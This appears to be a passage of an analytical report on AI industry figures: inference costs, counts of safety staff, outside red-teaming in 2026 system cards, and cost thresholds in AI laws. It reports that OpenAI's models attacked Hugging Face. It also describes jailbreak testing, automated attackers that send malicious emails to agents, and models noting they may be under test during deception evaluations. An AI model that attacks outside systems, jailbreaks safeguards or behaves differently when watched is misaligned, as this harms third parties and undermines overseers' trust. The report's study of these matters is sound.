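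A rough estimate can start from Kimi K3's 5.4 cents per million tokens. Suppose the provider pays 1.5 times the ownership cost for its chips, because it rents most of them, and paid traffic uses 60% of its capacity. The cost then rises to about 14 cents. The ranges below are judgements, each meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten:

| Input | Reason for the uncertainty | Factor either way |
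|---|---|---|
| Model size and design | Sevenfold gap between Kimi K3 and V4 Pro | 4 |
| Response speed and software | One setting nearly doubled the number of tokens | 2 |
| Share of capacity in paid use | Could be anywhere from 40% to 90% | 1.5 |
| Cost per chip-hour | Owned or rented chips, and the length of the contract | 1.5 |

If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 5, so the 90% range is roughly 3 to 70 cents per million tokens. The factor would fall to about 2.5 if Anthropic published the model's size and design, but exact figures for chip prices and idle time would barely narrow the range.

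The 14-cent estimate applies to long agent sessions, in which nearly all the tokens are cached. The central estimate is about $3.20 per million new input and output tokens, with a range of about 60 cents to $16. Applying the 14-cent figure to a chatbot, where a much larger share of the tokens is new, would greatly understate its cost.

List prices provide a partial check. For the same mix of tokens, Fable 5.2's list price is about 68 cents per million, so Anthropic would be selling at a loss if its cost were at the very top of the range. Outsiders estimated a gross margin of around 80% for the first half of 2026, which would put the cost at about 14 cents. The close match with the hardware estimate is partly luck, because that estimate could easily have been two or three times higher or lower.

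The choice of model matters even more in forecasts of how many AI agents the world could run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. With efficient open models, the same memory could support billions.

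## Two counts of safety staff

Nobody audits the number of people who work on safety at AI companies, and unlike costs, it can't be checked against price lists or chip data sheets. Two outside counts differ widely. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) in the whole field, but only 25 of them at OpenAI. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people at leading AI companies alone, some 200 of them at OpenAI (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). Much of the gap seems to come from different definitions of safety work.

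### Definitions and methods

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of Olson's column, reports that 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Olson calls the figure "a rough estimate". The summary puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. According to Mentat, Olson didn't define a safety role or disclose the counting method, so a modeller can't tell whether the 373 includes, for example, people who investigate abusive accounts.

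McAleese published the whole list, so readers can check each entry. It includes about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess", and nearly half of the technical entries are multiples of five.

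Most staff at the large companies don't work on safety, so for these companies McAleese started from published research agendas. McAleese aimed to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This gave 15 FTE at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. A separate table adds ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic. Neither table includes xAI.

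The technical entries add up to 629 FTE, and removing the 25 at three organisations that closed in 2024 leaves 604. The table's printed total is 645, which is probably left over from an earlier version that listed one organisation twice. The non-technical entries add up to 489, slightly below the 500 in the text.

### Readers' objections

Several readers thought McAleese had missed a lot of people. One, who worked on technical safety at a university, said that many academics do such research without calling their group an AI safety organisation. McAleese agreed that the post counts people at AI safety organisations and uses that number as a proxy for the field. The count leaves out researchers who split their time between ordinary benchmarks and alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend.

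Other entries are probably too high. McAleese listed 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A staff member there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing the most advanced AI, which would cut the entry to about six. McAleese offered to reduce it.

The entries for the companies surprised some readers. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the figures could be too low because the companies were growing fast, and that many more of their staff might work on safety some of the time. The list shows 31 technical safety workers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and half as many at OpenAI.

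McAleese also compared the new count of 604 technical FTE with a forecast from a 2022 post. The growth model in that post predicted 484 for 2025, which was 20% too low. McAleese had since added organisations to the list, including some that already existed in 2022. With a fuller list in 2022, the model might have predicted well over 484, so the 20% error can't be taken as a good result for a three-year forecast. The comparison also doesn't test whether the entry for any one company is right, because the same person guessed the sizes both times.

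One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 post put the technical field at under 50 people in 2016, and the new one put it at over 100. The reader suggested that if organisations tend to be added to the list years after they start work, the true number could be 50–100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 FTE in the technical field.

McAleese attributed the rise to a longer list and a different way of estimating past years. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while the new one assumes that it was always its current size. Google DeepMind, for instance, is counted as having 30 safety staff in every year from 2010. The new assumption raises the numbers for past years but not for 2025, so the current undercount is probably smaller than the reader's comparison suggests.

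McAleese fitted growth of 21% a year to the technical FTE, but the same assumption makes that rate too low if most organisations have grown since they started, because the early numbers are then too high. The rounded totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 give 26% a year, though some of that increase comes from the longer list. For the non-technical field, McAleese says that a straight line fits the data well and also that growth is about 30% a year. Percentage growth falls every year along a straight line, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the 30% will continue.

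### Company by company

| | Olson | McAleese, technical | McAleese, governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | 15 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | about 170, with Anthropic | 30 | 10 |
| Anthropic | about 170, with Google DeepMind | 40 | not listed |
| xAI | 2–3 | not listed | not listed |
| Total | about 373 | 85 | 20 |

Olson's total is 268 higher than McAleese's, and OpenAI accounts for 175 of that.

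OpenAI has since given the same figure as Olson. Zico Kolter, a member of its board, said in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there worked on safety. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups Kolter described:

- the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- the preparedness team, which handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks
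- the alignment team
- the model policy team, which writes the rules for how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Much of this falls outside McAleese's definition. An engineer who builds a filter for ChatGPT is making a product safer, and an investigator may be looking for customers who misuse it, but neither is doing the kind of research McAleese looked for in published agendas. Such people also seldom put their names on papers, so outsiders can easily miss them.

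The figure of 15 is close to older counts of a narrower group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most work, had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. An earlier insider account, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, listed roughly 100 research staff making models more capable, 30 working on alignment and 15 on policy. So 15 could be about right for people who study the long-term risks of AI, and 200 for everyone on a team with a safety task.

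Alignment staff made up 21% of researchers, according to that insider account. That figure isn't comparable to Olson's 3.4%, which is a share of all employees, including those in sales and finance.

Work on government policy explains little of the gap at OpenAI, since McAleese found only ten people working on governance there. Counting people who work on safety part of the time can't explain much either. If all of Kolter's 200 people spent only half their time on safety, they would still amount to 100 full-time equivalents, nearly seven times McAleese's technical figure. Kolter's list doesn't mention the engineers who protect OpenAI's own systems from hackers, and including them would widen the gap.

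At Anthropic and Google DeepMind the two counts are closer, with Olson's figure about twice McAleese's. But it is odd that these two companies together would have fewer safety staff than OpenAI alone. Olson's figure for OpenAI may be broader than those for the others, in which case the 373 mixes definitions and can't be used to rank the companies.

The choice of count also affects estimates of the whole field. These companies account for 105 of the 1,093 FTE in McAleese's two tables, or 10%. Using Olson's 373 instead raises the total to 1,361 and the companies' share to 27%. McAleese lists outside testers such as METR separately, so a company's number doesn't include the work they do for it.

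### Pledges, reorganisations and departures

OpenAI's best-known safety promise was about compute rather than staff. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. Because the amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips, falling to 2% after tenfold growth. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised compute, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

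OpenAI has since disbanded other safety teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts Mission Alignment at seven people. Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026) reports that they moved to other parts of the company. A safety staff of 200 would shrink by 3.5% if all seven stopped working on safety, but wouldn't shrink if they all continued that work elsewhere in the company. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

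Companies and journalists can disagree about whether a team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now handle biological and cyber risks. TNW reports that nobody appears to have lost a job, so a headcount would be the same before and after. It gives arguments that the change could help or harm safety: specialists may do better work next to the engineers who build the models, but no single team now sees all the risks together.

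Another change in July 2026 made safety staff harder to count. OpenAI put its research and safety teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Anyone counting by department now has to decide which of Glaese's staff count as safety staff. Kolter's figure of 200 predates the merger, so a different number in 2027 could reflect only new departmental boundaries.

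Departures attract more attention than their effect on a headcount would justify. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who left in the summer of 2026: the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams. Four people are 2% of a count of 200. If OpenAI replaced them all with new graduates, its count would not change, although the loss of experience might matter a great deal.

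The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in a safety index. Mentat notes that all four companies in Olson's count scored poorly on existential safety, the part of the index about risks to humanity's survival. Grades are judgements of how well prepared a company is, so a company's grade could fall while its safety team grows.

### What job postings can show

Job postings are one of the few regular sources on staffing, because companies publish them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the career pages of the leading AI companies for Epoch AI in early March 2026 (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). Research made up 7% of open roles at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic, while sales and related work made up 28% and 31%, respectively.

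These percentages describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none. A fully staffed safety team would have no openings. Recruitment also doesn't guarantee that a team will last. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was expanding its Preparedness team, about four months before the team's reported break-up.

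The categories are an even bigger problem for counting safety staff. For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay had an AI agent sort the open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The "Safety/Security" category includes AI safety, security engineering, and trust and safety (policing how people use a product), but alignment and interpretability researchers go under "Research". The safety share would therefore go up if a company advertised for an engineer to guard its passwords, and down if it advertised for an alignment researcher.

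Lindsay found that Anthropic had the most open safety roles, including engineers for its Safeguards team, which builds protections into the company's products. OpenAI was not publicly hiring for its alignment team, and its openings in this category were mostly in traditional security. Someone who saw only OpenAI's total for the category could mistake security hiring for alignment hiring.

Results also vary a lot between analyses. Lindsay found seven research postings at OpenAI, while Denain and Hutcheson's 7% comes to about 50. They say 21 chip-design jobs were 3% of OpenAI's openings, which implies about 700 openings in total. OpenAI may have advertised more research jobs between the two analyses, but a sevenfold difference probably also reflects different ways of classifying jobs.

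Career Portal Signal's *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026) found 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI and 195 in sales and related work, based on postings collected in May. The 195 were 29% of the total, so trust and safety was about 9%. That is roughly twice the share of OpenAI's employees who work on safety, if Kolter's 200 and a workforce of 4,500 are right. But the two percentages don't measure the same thing, because the 58 openings cover only some of Kolter's groups and may include jobs that Kolter left out. The difference between them therefore doesn't establish that the safety teams were growing faster than the company.

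Job postings are better evidence of the kind of safety work a company wants to do. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI for a researcher in biological and chemical risks. Both jobs are about preventing misuse, so a count limited to alignment would omit them. Postings also give pay, which helps convert staff numbers into dollars. OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for its role, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

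Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers can apply one set of categories to both companies over time. A trend measured this way is more reliable than a comparison of separate snapshots, though it doesn't show whether the companies filled the jobs.

### Total headcounts

Olson's 3.4% also depends on an uncertain total number of employees. Intelligibberish put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026 and Anthropic's at about 1,500. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms such as LeadIQ and RocketReach have estimated OpenAI's workforce at about twice the figures in press reports, but they don't publish their methods. A safety staff of 200 would be 4.4% of OpenAI's workforce if the company has 4,500 employees and 2.2% if it has 9,000.

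The share can also fall without anyone leaving. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it kept 200 safety staff, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%, although the amount of safety work might stay the same.

The dates of the counts also matter. Press reports suggest that Anthropic's workforce has roughly tripled each year, or grown about 20% every two months. Dividing a count of safety staff by a total headcount from two months later would make the safety share about a sixth too low.

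### Headcount and AI agents

A headcount measures research effort only if people do most of the research, and by mid-2026 AI agents were doing a growing share of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

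To include agents in a staff count, a modeller has to decide what an agent-workday is worth compared with a person's:

**effective staff = people × (1 + agent-workdays per human workday × value of an agent-workday)**

Suppose OpenAI's 200 safety staff used agents at the average rate for its researchers:

| Value of an agent-workday, in human workdays | Effective staff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 262 |
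| 0.5 | 510 |
| 1 | 820 |

The range is wide because an agent's running time is a poor guide to the value of its work. An agent can write in minutes a program that would take a person a day, or spend hours on an approach that fails. Agents also still depended on people. OpenAI found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what agents produced, so people still chose almost all the research questions, and a headcount is still a reasonable measure of that part of the work.

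Agent use also varies greatly between researchers. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Two teams of ten could therefore do very different amounts of work.

OpenAI reports these figures for its whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and doesn't give separate figures for safety. A comparison of headcounts overstates safety's share of the research effort if safety researchers use agents less than their colleagues, and understates it if they use agents more.

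Some safety work takes a lot of computing and few extra people. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, according to The Rundown AI, though the amount varies by workload. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge of 2023, which was for research. Monitoring takes more compute as agents do more work, even if the monitoring team stays the same size.

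A count of safety staff leaves out safety work by people on other teams and the compute used for safety. In July 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Teams across the research organisation had to rebuild their workflows under tighter restrictions. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the reinforcement-learning compute for its Astra models to test improvements in safety and security.

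Agent use is changing much faster than anyone publishes counts of safety staff. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling every month. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in three months, while Olson's and McAleese's counts appeared about six months apart.

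## Red-teamers in company safety reports

Counts of safety staff mostly cover a company's own employees, but outsiders do much of the red-teaming before a model's release. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. For example, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, four experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

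Red-teamers need a separate count because many are contractors, academics or civil servants who work on a model for a few days or weeks. The same testers also work for rival companies. Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks, tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models in September 2026, so adding its staff to each company's total would count them twice. McAleese's total for the field already includes METR's staff, so they shouldn't be added to it again.

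The main public source on red-teaming is the system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model, and engaged about 50 in total (*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023)). They had access to early versions of the model and to versions with unfinished safeguards. The headcount doesn't show how much time each expert spent on the work.

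OpenAI published the testers' names for a later model. The alphabetical list in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has more than 50 names before the letter M. Readers can check the list and look up the testers' backgrounds, but they can't work out how many hours the testers worked.

### Three system cards from 2026

The table compares the disclosures about outside testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The xAI column covers the card's paragraph on third-party assessment.

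| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, September | xAI, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bodies named | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan, Frontier Design Group | None |
| People | Not given | Five biologists in one exercise | Not given |
| Hours | Not given | About 74 for Trajectory Labs; 16 for the biologists' exercise | Not given |
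| Days of access | Three for Apollo Research | Not given for the firms testing cyber safeguards | Not given |
| Amount of testing | Over 30,000 runs by Apollo Research | Over 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs and 6,700 prompts by 10a Labs | Not given |
| Main gap | Names and staffing of four red-teaming firms | Hours at 10a Labs; number of crowd workers | Everything except the subjects tested |

OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It doesn't name them, so some of them could be bodies it names elsewhere. Anthropic also uses workers from data-work platforms for adversarial testing, but doesn't say how many. If there are many, they could outnumber all the specialists in the card.

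Some headcounts in system cards are easy to mistake for counts of red-teamers. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for its biology tests, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. Both helped OpenAI decide what to test and how to interpret the results, but the participants weren't necessarily attacking the model.

The exercise with five biologists is a borderline case. Anthropic calls it "beneficial red teaming", but the biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The exercise tested whether generalists with AI help could match specialists. Each biologist spent 16 hours on it, for a total of 80 person-hours. This is more than Trajectory Labs' reported total, so including the exercise would more than double the hours in a count based on this card.

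### Why the hours matter

Red-teamers often report finding nothing serious, which means more if they searched for longer. The four firms that tested OpenAI's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Without knowing how many hours the firms spent, a reader can't tell whether the safeguards withstood attacks for months or for a few days.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. This was because it had three days for testing, with only two days of fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read, and because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. AISI also had limited time, and couldn't complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

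Testers can also get more done in an hour when they have better access. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The four outside firms, unlike ordinary users, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A tester with this information can correct a failed attack much faster, so two companies could report the same hours for very different amounts of scrutiny.

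### The size of the outside testers

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but these are shared, so their value should not be counted in the institute's annual budget.

Dividing the funding by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee. This figure does not measure salaries, since the money also has to support policy, operations and strategy teams, and may cover computing and research grants. Not all 100 people test new models, because AISI also studies how to control AI systems, how they influence people and how society can adapt to them.

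Even an organisation's own website can be out of date. Another AI Security Institute page, which carried a post from December 2025, still listed "over 30" technical staff, less than a third of the newer figure.

If McAleese's estimate of 31 technical staff at METR was still right in 2026, METR had less than a third as many as AISI. Neither number measures how many people worked on a particular model, because both organizations test models from several companies and do their own research between releases.

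### Converting hours into full-time equivalents

When a company reports hours, the conversion is simple:

**FTE = hours worked ÷ full-time hours in the period**

Trajectory Labs' 74 hours equal 0.04 FTE over a year of 1,800 working hours, or 0.93 FTE over a two-week project of 80 working hours. Only the annual figure can be added to a company's annual safety staff.

The 74 hours cover one release, and Anthropic releases models often. It had published a card with external red-teaming for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the next card ten weeks after the September one. If Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on each of six releases in a year, that would total 444 hours, or about a quarter of an FTE.

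Even the reported hours are ambiguous. At 6,500 requests in 74 hours, the average is one every 41 seconds, which is fast for people writing careful attacks by hand. Scripts may have sent many of the requests, or several people may have worked at once. If the 74 hours were elapsed time and three people worked throughout, the total would be 222 person-hours. The more natural reading is that 74 is the total for everyone, but Anthropic doesn't specify.

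When a company gives no hours, the modeller has to guess them from something else. The ranges below rest on deliberately broad assumptions:

| What the company disclosed | Low assumption | High assumption | FTE over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs: 74 hours | As reported | As reported | 0.04 |
| Apollo Research: three days | 2 people, 8 hours a day | 10 people, 8 hours a day | 0.03–0.13 |
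| 10a Labs: 6,700 prompts | 5 minutes' work on one prompt in 20 | 5 minutes' work on every prompt | 0.02–0.31 |
| OpenAI: four firms | 74 hours each | 5 people each, full-time for three months | 0.16–5 |
| GPT-4: about 50 experts | 10 hours each | Half-time for seven months | 0.28–14.6 |

The top of the range for GPT-4 is over 50 times the bottom. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the estimate is 2 FTE, give or take a factor of 7. Figures for days of access give a much narrower estimate, but the row for Apollo leaves out the time its staff spent preparing tests before the access period and analysing results afterwards.

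These ranges are wide in relative terms but small compared with in-house teams. Even 5 FTE would add only 2.5% to OpenAI's 200 safety staff. The missing hours matter much more when comparing how thoroughly two companies had outsiders test their models.

### Red-teaming by AI systems

AI systems now generate many of the attacks, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to human effort. Apollo ran a single task 30,000 times in three days, or about once every nine seconds. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade against Fable 5.1. Anthropic has its own automated attacker, which can call the target model up to 400 times and go back to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach fails.

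OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, wrote malicious emails to test "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. In 100 trials, the agents received 16,600 attack emails, and none succeeded. If a person needed five minutes to write each one, the work would take 1,383 hours, or 0.77 FTE over a year. But each trial contained 166 attacks, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used new ones in each trial. If it reused the same 166, a person could have written them in 14 hours.

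OpenAI also gives a rare figure for the computing used in such tests. One part of its automated red-teaming for Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100 chip. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the same work would take about 63,000 H100-hours and cost $126,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than half the lowest base salary OpenAI advertised for its researcher in biological and chemical risks. The true cost was higher, because the 200,000 hours cover only the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

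Chip-hours shouldn't go into the FTE formula, because a chip-hour isn't an hour of a tester's work. Dividing 200,000 chip-hours by 1,800 would wrongly add 111 FTEs to the staff count. Automated red-teaming is better recorded separately, in dollars or chip-hours, next to the staff count. A fall in chip-hours from one safety report to the next wouldn't necessarily mean that a company tested less, because more efficient automated attackers find more weaknesses with the same computing.

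### Reporting duties

Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as rules that apply to its models. Both deal with outside testing, but neither requires companies to publish the number of testers or the hours they worked.

The California act requires large developers to summarise publicly how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A company can do this without giving any numbers.

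The EU code comes closer to what modellers need. Companies that sign it agree to describe the access and other resources they gave their own evaluation teams and independent outside evaluators. But they send this description to the EU's AI Office, and the code doesn't require them to publish it in full. Regulators may therefore have better information on testing resources than any system card provides.

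## How laws and economic models have used the figures

Legislators and economists have had to turn uncertain figures into exact numbers. A law with a cost threshold needs a rule for calculating the cost, and an economic model needs a starting value for each input. An error matters most when a developer's cost is close to the legal threshold or when the economic model's result is sensitive to the input.

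### Cost thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill's text, archived in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have required developers to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing partly that smaller, cheaper models could be just as dangerous.

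Using market prices treats developers alike whether they own or rent their chips. Google's amortised cost for Gemini Ultra was about $30 million, but the estimate based on rental prices is $192 million. If the bill had used each company's own costs, Google could have trained a much larger model than its competitors before reaching $100 million.

A run of exactly 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so its cost depends on the hourly price:

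| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| $1.17 (owning and running the chip, July 2026) | $82 million |
| $1.42 | $100 million |
| $2 | $140 million |
| $3 | $211 million |
| $5.52 (implied by the AI Index figure for Llama 3.1 405B) | $388 million |

At typical market prices, a model over the FLOP threshold was therefore usually over the dollar threshold too. But a developer that did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and kept its chips equally busy could halve the chip-hours and stay under the dollar threshold, paying $70 million at $2 an hour.

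The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, so the bill's definition excluded GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B whatever they cost. A $100 million threshold alone would have covered Gemini Ultra and Llama at the AI Index's rental prices but not at amortised cost. GPT-4 would have fallen below that threshold on both measures, but above it if the law had counted the whole development cost. Grok 4, at about $490 million, was well above both the compute and cost thresholds.

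A second dollar threshold in SB 1047 would have had no practical effect for years. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. On the assumptions above, that much computation costs $42 million at $2 an hour, so the $10 million threshold would matter only if the price fell below 47 cents an hour.

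New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, originally used the same pair of thresholds for a "frontier model". The bill text from the New York State Senate based the cost on "average published market prices" of cloud computing in the United States. Using published prices could make a large difference, because large customers often pay less than the list price. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $105 million at $1.50 an hour, so the same run could be just above the cost threshold at a discounted rate and far above it at list prices. Both states left developers to assess the cost reasonably.

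The act's main duties fell on "large developers", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model, so any developer that had trained one automatically passed the spending test. The total mattered only for developers whose frontier models were all distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, because a distilled model needed to cost only $5 million to count.

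Small differences in the price of a chip-hour could decide whether a distilled model counted as a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour and $4.2 million at $1.50. If a developer used that many hours to distil a frontier model, the distilled model would count at any price above $1.79 an hour.

### Why laws turned to FLOP and revenue

The EU's AI Act avoids arguments about prices by setting its threshold in FLOP rather than dollars. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but whether a model crosses that line can depend on what counts as training. The usual rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold. The EU's guidelines also count synthetic data and later fine-tuning, which could easily take the total above the threshold.

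A fixed FLOP threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A dollar threshold limits this growth. If rental costs fell as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the $140 million run would cost $94 million a year later. After five years, $100 million would buy about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a law that covered only models above both thresholds would leave out many that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

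A revenue threshold also exempts small developers, and accountants already check revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has the same threshold. Frontier developers with less revenue still have some duties, but not the additional ones for large developers.

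Revenue can be a poor guide to what a company is training. Anthropic's revenue was $390 million in 2024, so under this test it would not have been a large developer in 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion puts it well above the threshold for 2026. A company with rich investors and no products could train a model of any size without counting as a large developer.

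### GATE's starting values

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI could affect economic growth. In the model, spending on chips and research produces more computing power, which allows AI to do a larger share of the world's work. The extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE searches for the spending plan that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

These are five of its inputs:

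| Input | Default | Basis | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar of hardware | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year | Peak speed and price of one H100 | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| World spending on compute | $200 billion a year | Press report on AI companies' spending in 2024 | $50 billion to $800 billion |
| Largest training run so far | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
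| World spending on software research | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each | $1 billion to $25 billion |
| Training compute needed to automate all work | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | Comparisons with the brain and evolution | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |

*GATE*'s default for computing per dollar is probably too high. The paper prices an H100 at $30,000 in the main text and $40,000 in the appendix, and both prices give the same default after rounding. If the $30,000 covers only the chip, adding the server and network by Cottier and colleagues' method roughly doubles the cost. At 40% utilisation, a dollar would then buy about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a year, a fifth of the default.

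An error of that size has a fairly small effect on *GATE*'s forecast. The paper's appendix says training compute has recently grown by about five orders of magnitude per decade. At that pace, getting a fifth as much compute for the same money delays a given level of computing by about 17 months. Doubling the starting figure for the largest run, to 10²⁶ FLOP, brings full automation about seven months closer. By contrast, the date changes by 16 years between the low and high ends of the range for the compute needed for full automation. These conversions are rough, because spending in the model responds to its results. Still, better industry data would barely narrow the forecast while the compute needed for full automation remains so uncertain.

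*GATE*'s estimate for software research looks far too low. OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, although much of that went on computing, which the estimate leaves out. Even without computing, paying 50,000 researchers $330,000 each, the median from Cottier and colleagues, would cost $16.5 billion.

This error also has a limited effect. In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power of 0.14, so 3.3 times the spending raises the growth rate by only 18%. The direction of the effect depends on whether the user also changes the research productivity constant. If the constant stays the same, initial growth rises from 70% to 83% a year. If the user recalibrates it to keep initial growth at 70%, later growth is slower than before, because any future budget is now a smaller multiple of today's.

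The cost of expanding quickly has a much stronger effect. *GATE* adds a penalty for fast growth in the supply of chips:

**average price multiple = ((1 + a × r)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × r)**

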